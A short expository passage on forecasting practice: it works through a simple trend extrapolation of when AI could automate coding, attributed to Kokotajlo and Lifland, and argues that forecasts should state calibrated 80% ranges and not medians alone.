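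The next step is to compare the model's errors with those of a simple trend. Herrington compared World3's scenarios only with one another, so the results can't show whether the model did better than extending past growth rates. Lifland and colleagues give a simple alternative to their full model. In Kokotajlo's version, AI multiplies coding speed by 2 today, the multiplier's excess over 1 doubles every five months, and coding is automated when the multiplier reaches 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The resulting date is May 2028, six months later than Kokotajlo's overall median. The calculation is also easy to challenge. If AI multiplies coding speed by only 1.2 today, the date moves to May 2029.

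Finally, a forecast should include a range. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that automated coding would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland, using the same model, gave an 80% range of June 2027 to October 2070. Their medians alone, November 2027 and January 2030, would have hidden most of this disagreement. Ranges also let people check forecasts against results. Over many forecasts, about 80% of the results should fall inside such ranges, and if far fewer do, the forecasters should widen their ranges.
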